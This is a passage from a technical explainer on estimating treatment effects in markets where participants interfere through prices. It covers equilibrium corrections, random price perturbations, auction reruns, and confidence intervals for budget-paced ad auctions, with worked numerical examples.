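|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | – | 1 |
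| Half | $1.05 | 1.048 | 0.952 |
| All | $1.10 | 1 | – |

In a test that treats half the bidders, treated bidders buy about 0.095 more impressions than untreated bidders. After a full launch, every bidder buys the same amount as before, so the true effect on purchases is zero. Treated bidders could buy more in the test only because untreated bidders bought less.

The test estimates the effect on spending correctly, however. A treated bidder spends $1.10 and an untreated one $1 at any price, and a full launch also raises spending by 10%. The same experiment can therefore be badly biased for one outcome and unbiased for another, depending on whether the outcome responds to the price.

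*A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* relates such estimates to substitution and scale effects from demand theory. In the example, the test result for purchases is entirely substitution from untreated to treated bidders. After a full launch, there are no untreated bidders to substitute away from, and the scale of the market can't change because the number of impressions is fixed.

### A tuition subsidy

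In an influential paper, *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) studied how a $500 increase in tuition subsidies would affect college enrolment in the US. Earlier researchers had compared people who faced different tuition fees and applied the result to the whole country. But if many more people go to college, graduates become less scarce and earn less relative to other workers, which makes college less attractive.

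Heckman and colleagues built a model of the economy in which people choose how much to study, work and save, and wages depend on how many workers have each level of education. In the model, a tuition subsidy raised enrolment by 5.3% with wages held fixed, but by only 0.46% in the long run when wages could adjust.

In the short run, enrolment rose very little if people foresaw the change in wages, but rose by close to the 5.3% estimate if they assumed that current wages would last. Even a nationwide trial could therefore be misleading if it ended before people had learned what a degree was now worth.

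The study also shows why a control group can be hard to find. With a much larger subsidy of $5,000, about 97% of people made the same choice about college as they would have without it, but the subsidy still changed their wages. Heckman and colleagues point out that these people therefore can't serve as the control group in difference-in-differences.

These results come from a simulated economy, so their accuracy depends on its model of schooling, saving and wages. Later methods are designed to replace most of that model with an experiment.

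### Direct and indirect effects through prices

Munro, Kuang and Wager (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, showed how to estimate these effects by randomising individuals within a single market. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2025. The method relies mainly on four assumptions:

1. **Prices carry all the interference.** A participant's outcome depends on its own treatment and on the prices of a limited number of goods, which the analyst can observe.
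2. **Prices balance demand and supply.** In a large market, only one set of prices does so for any given treated share.
3. **Nobody has much market power.** Each participant's influence on prices disappears as the market grows.
4. **Behaviour responds smoothly to prices.** Individuals may change their behaviour abruptly at some price, but the average response has no jumps.

Let y(w, p) be the average outcome at price p for participants with treatment w, where w is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the rest. Let z(w, p) be their average net demand, meaning demand minus supply. With a single good, the two effects are

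direct effect = y(1, p) − y(0, p),

indirect effect = −(ξ_y / ξ_z) × [z(1, p) − z(0, p)].

Here p is the price during the test, and ξ_y and ξ_z are the changes in the average outcome and average net demand when the price rises by one unit. In a large market, the naive estimate measures the direct effect correctly.

In the formula for the indirect effect, the term in square brackets is the amount by which treatment raises net demand. Dividing it by −ξ_z gives the price increase that makes demand equal supply again, and multiplying by ξ_y gives the effect of that price increase on the outcome.

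With half the bidders treated in the example, the price is $1.05 and a treated bidder wants 0.095 more impressions. At that price, purchases fall by 0.95 impressions per dollar of price increase, so the price has to rise by 0.095/0.95, or 10 cents. This lowers average purchases by 0.095, which cancels the direct effect. For spending, ξ_y is zero because bidders spend the same amount at any price, so the indirect effect is zero too.

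The sum of the two effects is the effect of a small increase in the treated share, scaled up as if every further increase had the same effect. Munro and colleagues say that estimating the full effect from one connected market requires further assumptions, because it involves predicting behaviour at prices far from those in the test.

The scaling can fail when there is a reserve price. Suppose the 100 bidders would spend $0.80 each without the tool and $1.10 with it, and the reserve is $1. With half of them treated, the bidders together buy 95 of the 100 impressions at $1. Treating one more bidder would not change the price, so the indirect effect appears to be zero and the estimated total effect is 0.3 impressions per bidder. But a full launch would use up all 100 impressions and push the price to $1.10. Purchases would rise by only 0.2 per bidder, from 0.8 to 1. A platform could detect this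 error by repeating the test with a larger treated share.

### Small random price changes

An ordinary experiment can't measure ξ_y and ξ_z because everyone in it faces the same market price. Munro and colleagues therefore add a second randomisation, independent of the treatment, that gives each participant either a small discount or a surcharge of the same size, with equal probability. They suggest about 1–2% of the price, which should be large enough for participants to notice but too small to disrupt the market. The changes average out to zero, so the market price barely moves.

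If U_i is participant i's price change, Y_i its outcome and Z_i its net demand, the estimate of the ratio ξ_y/ξ_z is

γ̂ = Σ_i U_iY_i / Σ_i U_iZ_i.

The estimated indirect effect is −γ̂ times the difference in average net demand between the treatment and control groups. In the example, a bidder that pays a 1% surcharge buys about 1% fewer impressions but spends the same amount. The ratio is therefore 1 for purchases and 0 for spending, as the formula requires.

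Small price changes provide little information about each participant. The standard error of the indirect effect is proportional to 1/(h√n), where n is the number of participants and h is the size of the price change. Doubling the size of the price changes therefore improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of participants. But larger changes disturb the market more, and the estimate no longer measures the response close to the current price.

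### Eggs in the Philippines

Munro and colleagues illustrated the method with a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines, which Filmer and colleagues had earlier studied by randomising whole villages. In the villages that received transfers, children in eligible families became healthier, but children in ineligible families did worse. A likely reason is that eligible families bought more eggs and other fresh protein, which raised prices in remote villages where supply was limited.

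Munro and colleagues used these data to build a model of one remote village, then simulated an experiment that randomised households within it. Munro, Kuang and Wager's *Supplemental Appendix for Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* gives the model's parameters, which make it possible to trace the indirect effect:

1. At a fixed price, the transfers raise demand by about 0.13 eggs per person per week, averaged over the village.
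2. A price increase of one peso lowers weekly demand by 0.38 eggs per person and raises supply by 0.33, so it closes a gap of 0.71 eggs.
3. The price therefore rises by about 0.19 pesos, from 6.07 to 6.26.
4. At the higher price, people eat about 0.07 fewer eggs a week.
5. Each egg a week adds 1.85 to a child's height-for-age score, so the indirect effect is about −0.13.

The score measures a child's height in standard deviations from the norm for the child's age. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 2,000 households each, the average estimates were 0.317 for the direct effect and −0.132 for the indirect effect. The total effect was therefore about 0.185, so an ordinary experiment would have overstated the benefit by about 70%.

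The estimates were almost unbiased, but the estimated indirect effect varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.082. In most experiments of this size, its 95% confidence interval would have included zero, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the transfers had no effect on other families.

The simulation also builds in the main assumption, that only egg prices connect one household to another. Some of its parameters are uncertain too. The response of demand to price comes from other research, and a gain of 1.85 standard deviations from one egg a week is implausibly large, so it probably reflects broader changes in diet. The simulation shows that the statistics work when the assumptions hold, but nobody has yet shown that the assumptions hold in the village.

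### Local experimentation

Wager and Xu (2020), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, developed a related method for choosing how much a platform should pay suppliers such as drivers. As in the Uber example, drivers compete for a limited number of trips, so an ordinary test that raises pay for a few of them overestimates how many drivers a general pay rise would attract.

Each day, the platform offers every driver the standard payment p plus or minus a small random amount. Comparing the two groups gives Δ, the increase in the share of drivers who work when one driver's pay rises by a dollar and everyone else's stays the same. Wager and Xu show that in a large market, the response to a general pay rise is

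Δ / (1 + e × pΔ/μ),

where μ is the share of drivers who currently work, and e is the percentage by which trips per driver fall when the number of working drivers rises by 1%.

Suppose the standard payment is $20 and half of all drivers work. Of those offered $20.50, 51.25% work, compared with 48.75% of those offered $19.50, so Δ is 0.025. If e is 0.6, the denominator is 1 + 0.6 × 20 × 0.025/0.5 = 1.6. Raising every driver's payment by one dollar would therefore increase the share who work by about 1.6 percentage points, less than the 2.5-point difference between the two groups. When demand far exceeds what drivers can serve, e is close to zero and the ordinary test is nearly right.

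The platform can use the corrected response to adjust its standard payment a little each day. In one simulation, the payment started at 30 and soon settled near 17, close to the most profitable level. Changing everyone's pay from day to day would be a more direct way to learn, but the weather could affect profits more than the change in pay did, and the platform would sometimes offer everyone a very bad rate.

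Wager and Xu's method requires the platform to know how trips per driver depend on supply and demand, but not what drivers' preferences are. Their model also assumes that drivers correctly anticipate how much work they will get each day, and that one day's conditions don't affect later days. But Uber's drivers seem to have needed about eight weeks to adjust to a fare increase.

### Rerunning the auction

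The random price changes are unnecessary if the platform knows exactly how bids determine prices. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, uses this fact for auctions and centralised systems that assign pupils to schools. In both, participants affect one another only through cutoffs, such as the lowest winning bid or the lowest score a school admits.

Suppose 100 bidders each want one of 50 impressions, and all winners pay the same price, set just high enough to leave 50 winners. Without treatment, their bids are spread evenly between $0 and $1, so the price is 50 cents. The treatment is better predictions of sales, which would raise every treated bidder's bid by 10%. In a test that treats half the bidders, the price is about 52.4 cents, and 52.4% of treated bidders win, compared with 47.6% of the others.

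To find the effect of a full launch, the platform can count each treated bid twice and rerun the auction, which gives a price of 55 cents. Doing the same with the untreated bids gives 50 cents. Half the bidders win in either case, so a full launch would raise the price by 5 cents and leave the share of winners unchanged. This method covers the full change from treating nobody to treating everyone, unlike the formula for small changes in the treated share.

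Munro applied a more general version of the method to school admissions in Chile, comparing families who knew about government information on school quality with similar families who did not. The information appeared to raise low-income families' access to good schools by 1.5 percentage points when competition for places was ignored, and by 0.7 points when it was included. Families weren't randomly assigned to know about the information, so both estimates depend on how well the analysis adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

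The method assumes that a treated bidder would make the same bid however many others were treated. This holds if truthful bidding is always best. Munro notes that the assumption fails in first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on rivals' bids, and when bidders share information. It also fails for an autobidder with a budget, even in a second-price auction, because the software lowers its bids when prices rise. For such bidders, a platform would have to recompute the pacing multipliers and prices together, as models of a pacing equilibrium do.

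### Other recent extensions

*Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) considers coupons, which affect behaviour only through the price after the discount, so the treatment is itself a price change. If each of the 100 bidders spends $1 and gets a 10% discount, the listed price rises to about $1.11 and they still pay $1 per impression. But in a test that gave the discount to only a few bidders, those bidders would buy 11% more.

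*Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) adds a local effect that does not depend on prices, so that

total effect = direct effect + local indirect effect + price effect.

In an ad market, the local effect could come from an agency that manages several advertisers' accounts. If the agency sees that a new bidding strategy works for a treated client, it may use the same strategy for an untreated one. The untreated client's results then change even if prices stay the same, and the formula based only on prices leaves out this change.

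A check that Huber proposes for estimates of interference could help detect effects that do not work through prices. It looks at participants who, in theory, should not be affected. If advertisers whose impressions have not changed in price still respond to other advertisers' treatment, something other than prices must connect them.

### How well ad auctions fit

An ad platform is a convenient place to run these experiments because it records every purchase, can add small random surcharges automatically and often has thousands of advertisers. The methods suit changes that the platform can make for one advertiser at a time, such as a discount or new bidding software. They are harder to use for a payment rule that must apply to everyone in an auction. Contracts may also rule out different prices for different advertisers, as Yahoo's did for floors. Munro and colleagues suggest using price differences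 between products or over time instead, but this requires further assumptions about what else differs.

A large exchange has many prices because impressions differ by user, page and time of day. A higher price for one type of impression can shift demand to others. With 1,000 types, ξ_z becomes a matrix with a million entries, one for the effect of each price on the demand for each type. A platform could combine similar types, but the prices within a group might move differently. Munro and colleagues leave markets with a continuous range of prices to future work.

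Knowing the average price may not be enough in a first-price auction either. Suppose an impression is worth 80 cents to a bidder, and its rival's bids average 25 cents. The bidder's best response is just above 25 cents if the rival always bids 25 cents, but 40 cents if the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents. A rule change that altered the spread of bids but not their average would therefore affect bidders in a way the average price does not show.

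Individual auctions are also thin. An exchange may have thousands of bidders, but only a few may want a given impression, and one of them sets the price. When participants have market power, the difference between treated and control outcomes can be wrong even as a measure of the direct effect. In Demiroglu's simulated subsidy market with four firms, subsidising one firm raised its profit by 125 units if its rivals' treatment stayed the same, but the treated-minus-control difference was 151.

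The gap arises because the two groups face different competition. When two of the four firms have the subsidy, each subsidised firm has one subsidised rival and each unsubsidised firm has two. Subsidising everyone raised a firm's profit by only 46 units, 79 less than the direct effect of 125, so each of its three subsidised rivals reduced its profit by about 26. Unsubsidised firms face one more subsidised rival, which raises the difference between the groups from 125 to about 151. The gap shrank from 22% of the direct effect with four firms to 13% with eight. A keyword with two or three serious bidders could have the same problem, even on a platform with thousands of advertisers.

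When autobidders have return targets, a second-price market may have several equilibria. The measured price responses then describe small movements around the current equilibrium and give no information about a jump to a different one.

Shared training data can also make outcomes depend on more than prices. In the earlier first-price test with shared data, the bidders' behaviour depended on both current prices and which auctions had supplied the data. Short sellers who moved between stocks during the uptick-rule pilot may likewise have been responding to the restriction rather than to share prices.

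### Responses that take longer than the test

Even when all interference works through prices, the platform measures only the responses that occur during the experiment. An autobidder can react to a surcharge of 1–2% within hours because it tracks what it pays, but the people who set its budget may never notice a change that is much smaller than normal weekly price fluctuations.

Suppose the bidding tool again raises demand by 10% at any given price. In the first few weeks, advertisers keep their spending fixed, so a 1% price increase reduces purchases by about 1%. Over a year, they also cut their budgets when prices rise, so the same increase reduces purchases by about 1.5%. With 100 impressions for sale, a full launch would raise the price from $1 to about $1.066 in the long run, and revenue would rise by 6.6%. The formula gives this answer if the platform uses the long-run price response,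 but it would predict 10% if the platform used the response measured in a two-week test.

The platform could keep each advertiser's surcharge or discount in place for several months and check whether the response keeps growing. That would give people time to revise their budgets, but the price differences would have to be large enough for them to notice. Advertisers who noticed might complain or move their spending to accounts with a discount.

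## Treating a budget-paced ad market as one equilibrium

An autobidder with a budget links all the auctions it enters, because money it spends in one is not available for the others. A budget-split experiment removes this link between the two test groups, but auctions within each group remain linked, which makes the precision of the result hard to judge.

Analysts usually calculate a standard error by treating each auction as a separate observation, which is valid if the auctions' prices are independent. But in a market with budgets, one extra impression can change the bids for all the others. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* says that in a budget-split test "we essentially have only two samples", one market under each rule.

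Liao and Kroer (2024) extended that work in *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions*. They showed that a platform can still calculate a valid confidence interval if each group's market has reached a particular kind of equilibrium.

### First-price pacing equilibrium

Suppose a platform sells impressions in first-price auctions and bids on the advertisers' behalf. Bidder i has a budget B_i and values impression j at v_ij. The platform gives it a pacing multiplier β_i between 0 and 1 and bids β_i v_ij. The multipliers form a first-price pacing equilibrium if the platform can allocate the impressions so that:

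1. Only the highest bidders win an impression, and they pay what they bid. Tied bidders can share.
2. Every impression with a positive price sells in full, and nobody exceeds their budget.
3. Any bidder that has money left over has a multiplier of 1.

For example, two bidders compete for two impressions, A and B. Bidder 1 has a budget of $5 and bidder 2 has $10.

| Impression | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Bidder 1's bid | Bidder 2's bid | Price |
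|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | $2 | $5.00 | $2 | $5 |
| B | $4 | $3 | $2.50 | $3 | $3 |

If both multipliers were 1, bidder 1 would win both impressions and owe $12, so its multiplier has to fall. Once that multiplier is below 0.75, bidder 1 loses B to bidder 2 and pays only for A. It spends exactly $5 when its multiplier is 0.625. Bidder 2 spends $3 of its $10, so its multiplier stays at 1. Revenue is $8.

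Bidder 1 could have won A with a bid just above $2. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a first-price pacing equilibrium does not require bidders to best-respond to one another. The model therefore leaves out bid shading. It fits better when the platform's own software does the bidding than when outside firms bid on an open exchange and try to pay as little as possible.

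### One optimisation problem

The equilibrium multipliers are the ones that minimise

Σ_j max_i (β_i v_ij) − Σ_i B_i log β_i,

with every β_i at most 1. The first sum adds up the highest bids. The second part grows as multipliers fall, especially for bidders with large budgets.

To see why the minimum is an equilibrium, suppose β_i rises slightly. The first sum increases at the rate V_i, the total value of the impressions that bidder i wins, and the second part decreases at the rate B_i/β_i. At the minimum the two rates are equal, so β_i V_i = B_i. The left side is what the bidder pays, so the bidder spends exactly its budget. If the bidder can't spend its whole budget even with a multiplier of 1, the expression is still falling there, so the multiplier stays at that upper limit.

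In the example, the expression near the equilibrium is

8β₁ + 3β₂ − 5 log β₁ − 10 log β₂.

The function's slope in β₁ is 8 − 5/β₁, which is zero at β₁ = 0.625. Its slope in β₂ is 3 − 10/β₂, which is −7 at β₂ = 1, and the 7 is bidder 2's unspent budget.

The expression is convex, or bowl-shaped, and has a single lowest point that standard methods can find. A market of this kind therefore has only one set of equilibrium multipliers and prices. Economists call this minimization problem an Eisenberg–Gale program. They first used such programs for Fisher markets, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods.

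### From sampled auctions to a standard error

Liao and Kroer treat the t impressions in a test as a random sample from the platform's long-run supply. Dividing the expression by t does not move its lowest point, and gives

(1/t) Σ_j max_i (β_i v_ij) − Σ_i b_i log β_i,

where b_i is bidder i's budget per impression. The first term is now an average over sampled auctions. With an unlimited sample, it would become the true average, and the solution would give the long-run multipliers and revenue. Statisticians have well-developed methods for measuring how far the minimum of a sample average is likely to be from the minimum of the true average. Liao and Kroer adapted these methods and proved that, under the conditions described below, the error in average revenue is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

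Liao and Kroer's result holds for a fixed number of bidders as the number of impressions grows, while Munro and colleagues' method requires many participants, none with much influence on prices. Liao and Kroer's method could therefore be the better fit for a market dominated by a few large advertisers.

The standard error has to account for each impression's own price and its effect on the other prices. Suppose impressions like A and B arrive with equal probability, and bidder 1 can spend an average of $2.50 per impression. If a sample contains more As than usual, bidder 1's multiplier falls, so it still spends exactly its budget. Revenue varies only with the number of Bs, and bidder 2 pays $3 for each B.

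Liao and Kroer show that a simple formula works if close contests between the top two bids are rare enough. The platform sets the price to zero for every impression won by a paced bidder (one with a multiplier below 1), then takes the standard deviation of the adjusted prices. In the example, the adjusted prices are $0 and $3, so the standard deviation is $1.50. The ordinary calculation uses $5 and $3 and gives $1, a third too low.

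The ordinary calculation can also overstate the standard error. If every bidder spends its whole budget, revenue equals the sum of the budgets whatever impressions arrive, so its true standard error is zero.

### The interval for a budget-split test

The platform assigns each impression to the treatment group with probability π and gives that group the same share of every budget. The estimated effect is the difference in average revenue per impression, R₁ − R₀. Its confidence interval is

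R₁ − R₀ ± z √( [σ₁²/π + σ₀²/(1 − π)] / t ),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations that account for budgets, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Suppose a change in how ads appear raises B's value to bidder 2 from $3 to $3.20, which raises average revenue from $4.00 to $4.10 per impression. With 20,000 impressions split equally, σ₁ is $1.60, σ₀ is $1.50, and the interval is about 10 ± 4.3 cents. The ordinary calculation would give ± 2.6 cents.

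If the change instead raised bidder 1's value for A by 10%, bidder 1's multiplier would fall to about 0.57 and revenue would stay the same. In their earlier analysis of budget-split tests, Liu and colleagues assumed that the treatment did not affect pacing, so they did not include this adjustment.

The interval is valid only under several conditions:

- **Both markets are in equilibrium.** Values and budgets are fixed, and the platform knows them.
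- **Impressions are independent draws from a stable supply.** Seasonal changes break this condition, and so may several visits by the same user.
- **Average revenue changes smoothly with the multipliers.** Exact ties must be negligible. If bidder 1 had $7.50, it would tie with bidder 2 for every B, and the condition would fail.
- **No bidder is exactly at the limit of its budget.** A bidder with a multiplier of 1 must have money left over. Bidder 2 would break this condition with a budget of exactly $3.

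Liao and Kroer relaxed the last condition in *Bootstrapping Fisher Market Equilibrium and First-Price Pacing Equilibrium* (2024). They found that the usual bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed auctions, can give wrong confidence intervals when such bidders are present, and they developed versions that work.

The method covers changes that alter the value of impressions, such as a new page design, better click predictions or a filter for low-quality ads. Liao and Kroer's examples do not include reserve prices. In principle, a platform could represent a reserve as an extra bidder with an unlimited budget and exclude that bidder's payments from revenue, but the variance formula would need the same adjustment. The method measures the effect per impression, so if a new rule made users leave the site sooner, the platform would need to account for the lost impressions, as Yu's method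 does.

### Results on simulated markets

Liao and Kroer built simulated markets from one day of data on the Chinese ad platform iPinYou, with 1.8 million impressions and five advertisers. They estimated how likely users were to click on each advertiser's ads, then created more advertisers by mixing the estimates and adding noise. The table shows how often 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect in tests with 50 bidders, 30% of them unpaced. Each figure comes from 100 simulated tests.

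| Share treated | Coverage, 100 impressions | Coverage, 600 impressions | Average width at 600, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 88% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 95% | 93% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 92% | 94% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 85% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 76% | 96% | 9.5 |

With 100 repetitions, chance alone can easily move coverage six points from 90%, so the intervals worked well for even splits. With 90% treated, they were unreliable in small samples and, on average, extremely wide in larger ones.

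Another simulation suggests that the ordinary standard error is often adequate. In markets with 80 bidders and 800 impressions, ordinary 90% intervals for revenue contained the true value 87% to 91% of the time when at least some bidders were unpaced, and the new intervals did about as well. But when every bidder spent its whole budget, the ordinary interval was 0.28 wide, while the simple formula correctly gave a width of almost zero. The more general formula, which estimates numerically how the multipliers respond, gave 0.27, so it barely narrowed the interval in a sample of that size.

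### Many tests at once

A company may want to run dozens of budget-split tests at once. If it divided each advertiser's money among ten tests with two groups each, a $100 budget would become 20 budgets of $5. Such small budgets could change how the market behaves, particularly for small advertisers.

Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria*, propose running each test in a different part of the market. The team included researchers at Meta, which used the design as follows:

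1. It counts how often each pair of advertisers is among the top bidders for the same impression.
2. It groups advertisers into submarkets that compete with one another as little as possible, while keeping each submarket similar to the whole market.
3. It runs a separate budget-split test in each submarket.

Meta compared this design with standard budget-split tests in 99 pairs of experiments. In 75% of pairs, the two designs agreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or neutral. Agreement rose to 79% after the researchers removed experiments that failed a check on another metric.

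They compare these figures with a best possible agreement of 81.5%. Two independent tests of a change with no effect would agree this often at the 90% confidence level, because both are neutral with probability 0.9² and both show the same false sign with probability 2 × 0.05². For changes with large effects, two sound tests would agree more often. The gap between 75% and 81.5% could be due to chance, since it is less than two standard errors with 99 pairs. The results suggest that submarket tests usually lead to the same decision, but they don't show how close either design comes to the effect of a full launch.

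### Correcting for shared impressions

Some impressions attract advertisers from more than one submarket. If a test in one submarket makes its advertisers bid more, an advertiser in another may lose some of these shared impressions. That advertiser then has more of its budget left for other impressions, so its multiplier rises.

Suppose a paced bidder can spend an average of $1 per impression, and each impression that only bidders in its own submarket want is worth $2 to it. If there are no shared impressions and it wins every impression, its multiplier is 0.5. If 10% of impressions are shared and it loses all of those, its budget has to cover only 90% as many purchases, so its multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, which is 11% too high.

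Liao and colleagues correct this by calculating how fast the multipliers change with the share of shared impressions, then extending that slope in a straight line to a share of zero. They call the result a debiased surrogate. For a single paced bidder, when close contests are rare enough, it is

β̃ = β_α − α δ/h, with h = b/β_α².

Here α is the share of shared impressions, β_α is the observed multiplier and b is the budget per impression. The term δ is the average value the bidder wins from an unshared impression minus the average value it wins from a shared one, counting lost impressions as zero. In the example, δ is 2 and h is 3.24, so the corrected multiplier is 0.556 − 0.1 × 2/3.24 ≈ 0.494. The error falls from 11% to about 1%.

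The correction removes the part of the error proportional to α, and the remaining error shrinks faster than α does. The correction works less well when many impressions are shared. If 20% were shared, the observed multiplier in the example would be 25% too high and the corrected one about 6% too low.

To estimate revenue, the platform calculates what each unshared impression would sell for at the corrected multipliers and averages these prices. It does this for both test groups and subtracts one average from the other.

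Liao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated markets with 40 bidders, two submarkets and 10,000 unshared impressions, using values and budgets from past bidding data. The corrected multipliers and revenue were much closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones, but the confidence intervals performed less well. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the surrogate, and the width of the revenue intervals as a share of revenue.

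| Shared impressions | Multipliers: coverage | Revenue, conservative interval: coverage (width) | Revenue, bootstrap interval: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88% | 100% (24%) | 95% (4.4%) |
| 17% | 85% | 100% (23%) | 87% (4.3%) |
| 23% | 85% | 100% (21%) | 81% (4.1%) |
| 29% | 83% | 100% (20%) | 90% (4.0%) |
| 33% | 83% | 100% (19%) | 90% (3.9%) |

The conservative intervals are too wide to detect the changes of a few percent that platforms usually care about, and the bootstrap intervals miss too often once many impressions are shared. The intervals may also contain the true revenue less often than the table indicates, because the simulation checked whether each one contained the surrogate, which has some error.

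The corrected estimate describes a submarket with no shared impressions. If that submarket differs from the whole market, removing interference won't make the estimate apply to the whole market.

### Budgets, return targets and second-price auctions

The assumption of fixed budgets matters most for the long-run effect. In the model, an advertiser that exhausts its budget under both rules spends the same amount under each. Liao and Kroer consider 30% a realistic share of unpaced bidders, so the model rules out any change in spending by most of the other 70%.

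In the two-bidder example, better targeting that makes A worth $8.80 to bidder 1 has no effect on revenue. But bidder 1 now gets more for its money. If it later raised its budget from $5 to $5.50, revenue would rise from $8 to $8.50. A narrow confidence interval around zero would not rule this out, because it measures only the uncertainty from sampling impressions.

The model also describes the multipliers that would have been right for the whole test, but real bidding software has to find them during the test. A platform could leave out the first few days of data and check whether multipliers are still drifting, but a test shorter than the adjustment period would not measure the equilibrium. The design is also awkward for testing changes to the form in which advertisers enter budgets and targets, because advertisers usually set up a campaign only once.

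Bidders with return targets require a different model because their multipliers can exceed 1. Liao and colleagues leave parallel tests with such bidders to future work.

Second-price auctions are harder still, because budget-paced bidders can have several equilibria in them. According to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026), finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard. If the two halves of a budget-split test settled in different equilibria, the confidence interval would not account for that source of error. Liao and Kroer expect any comparable theory for second-price auctions to be much weaker.
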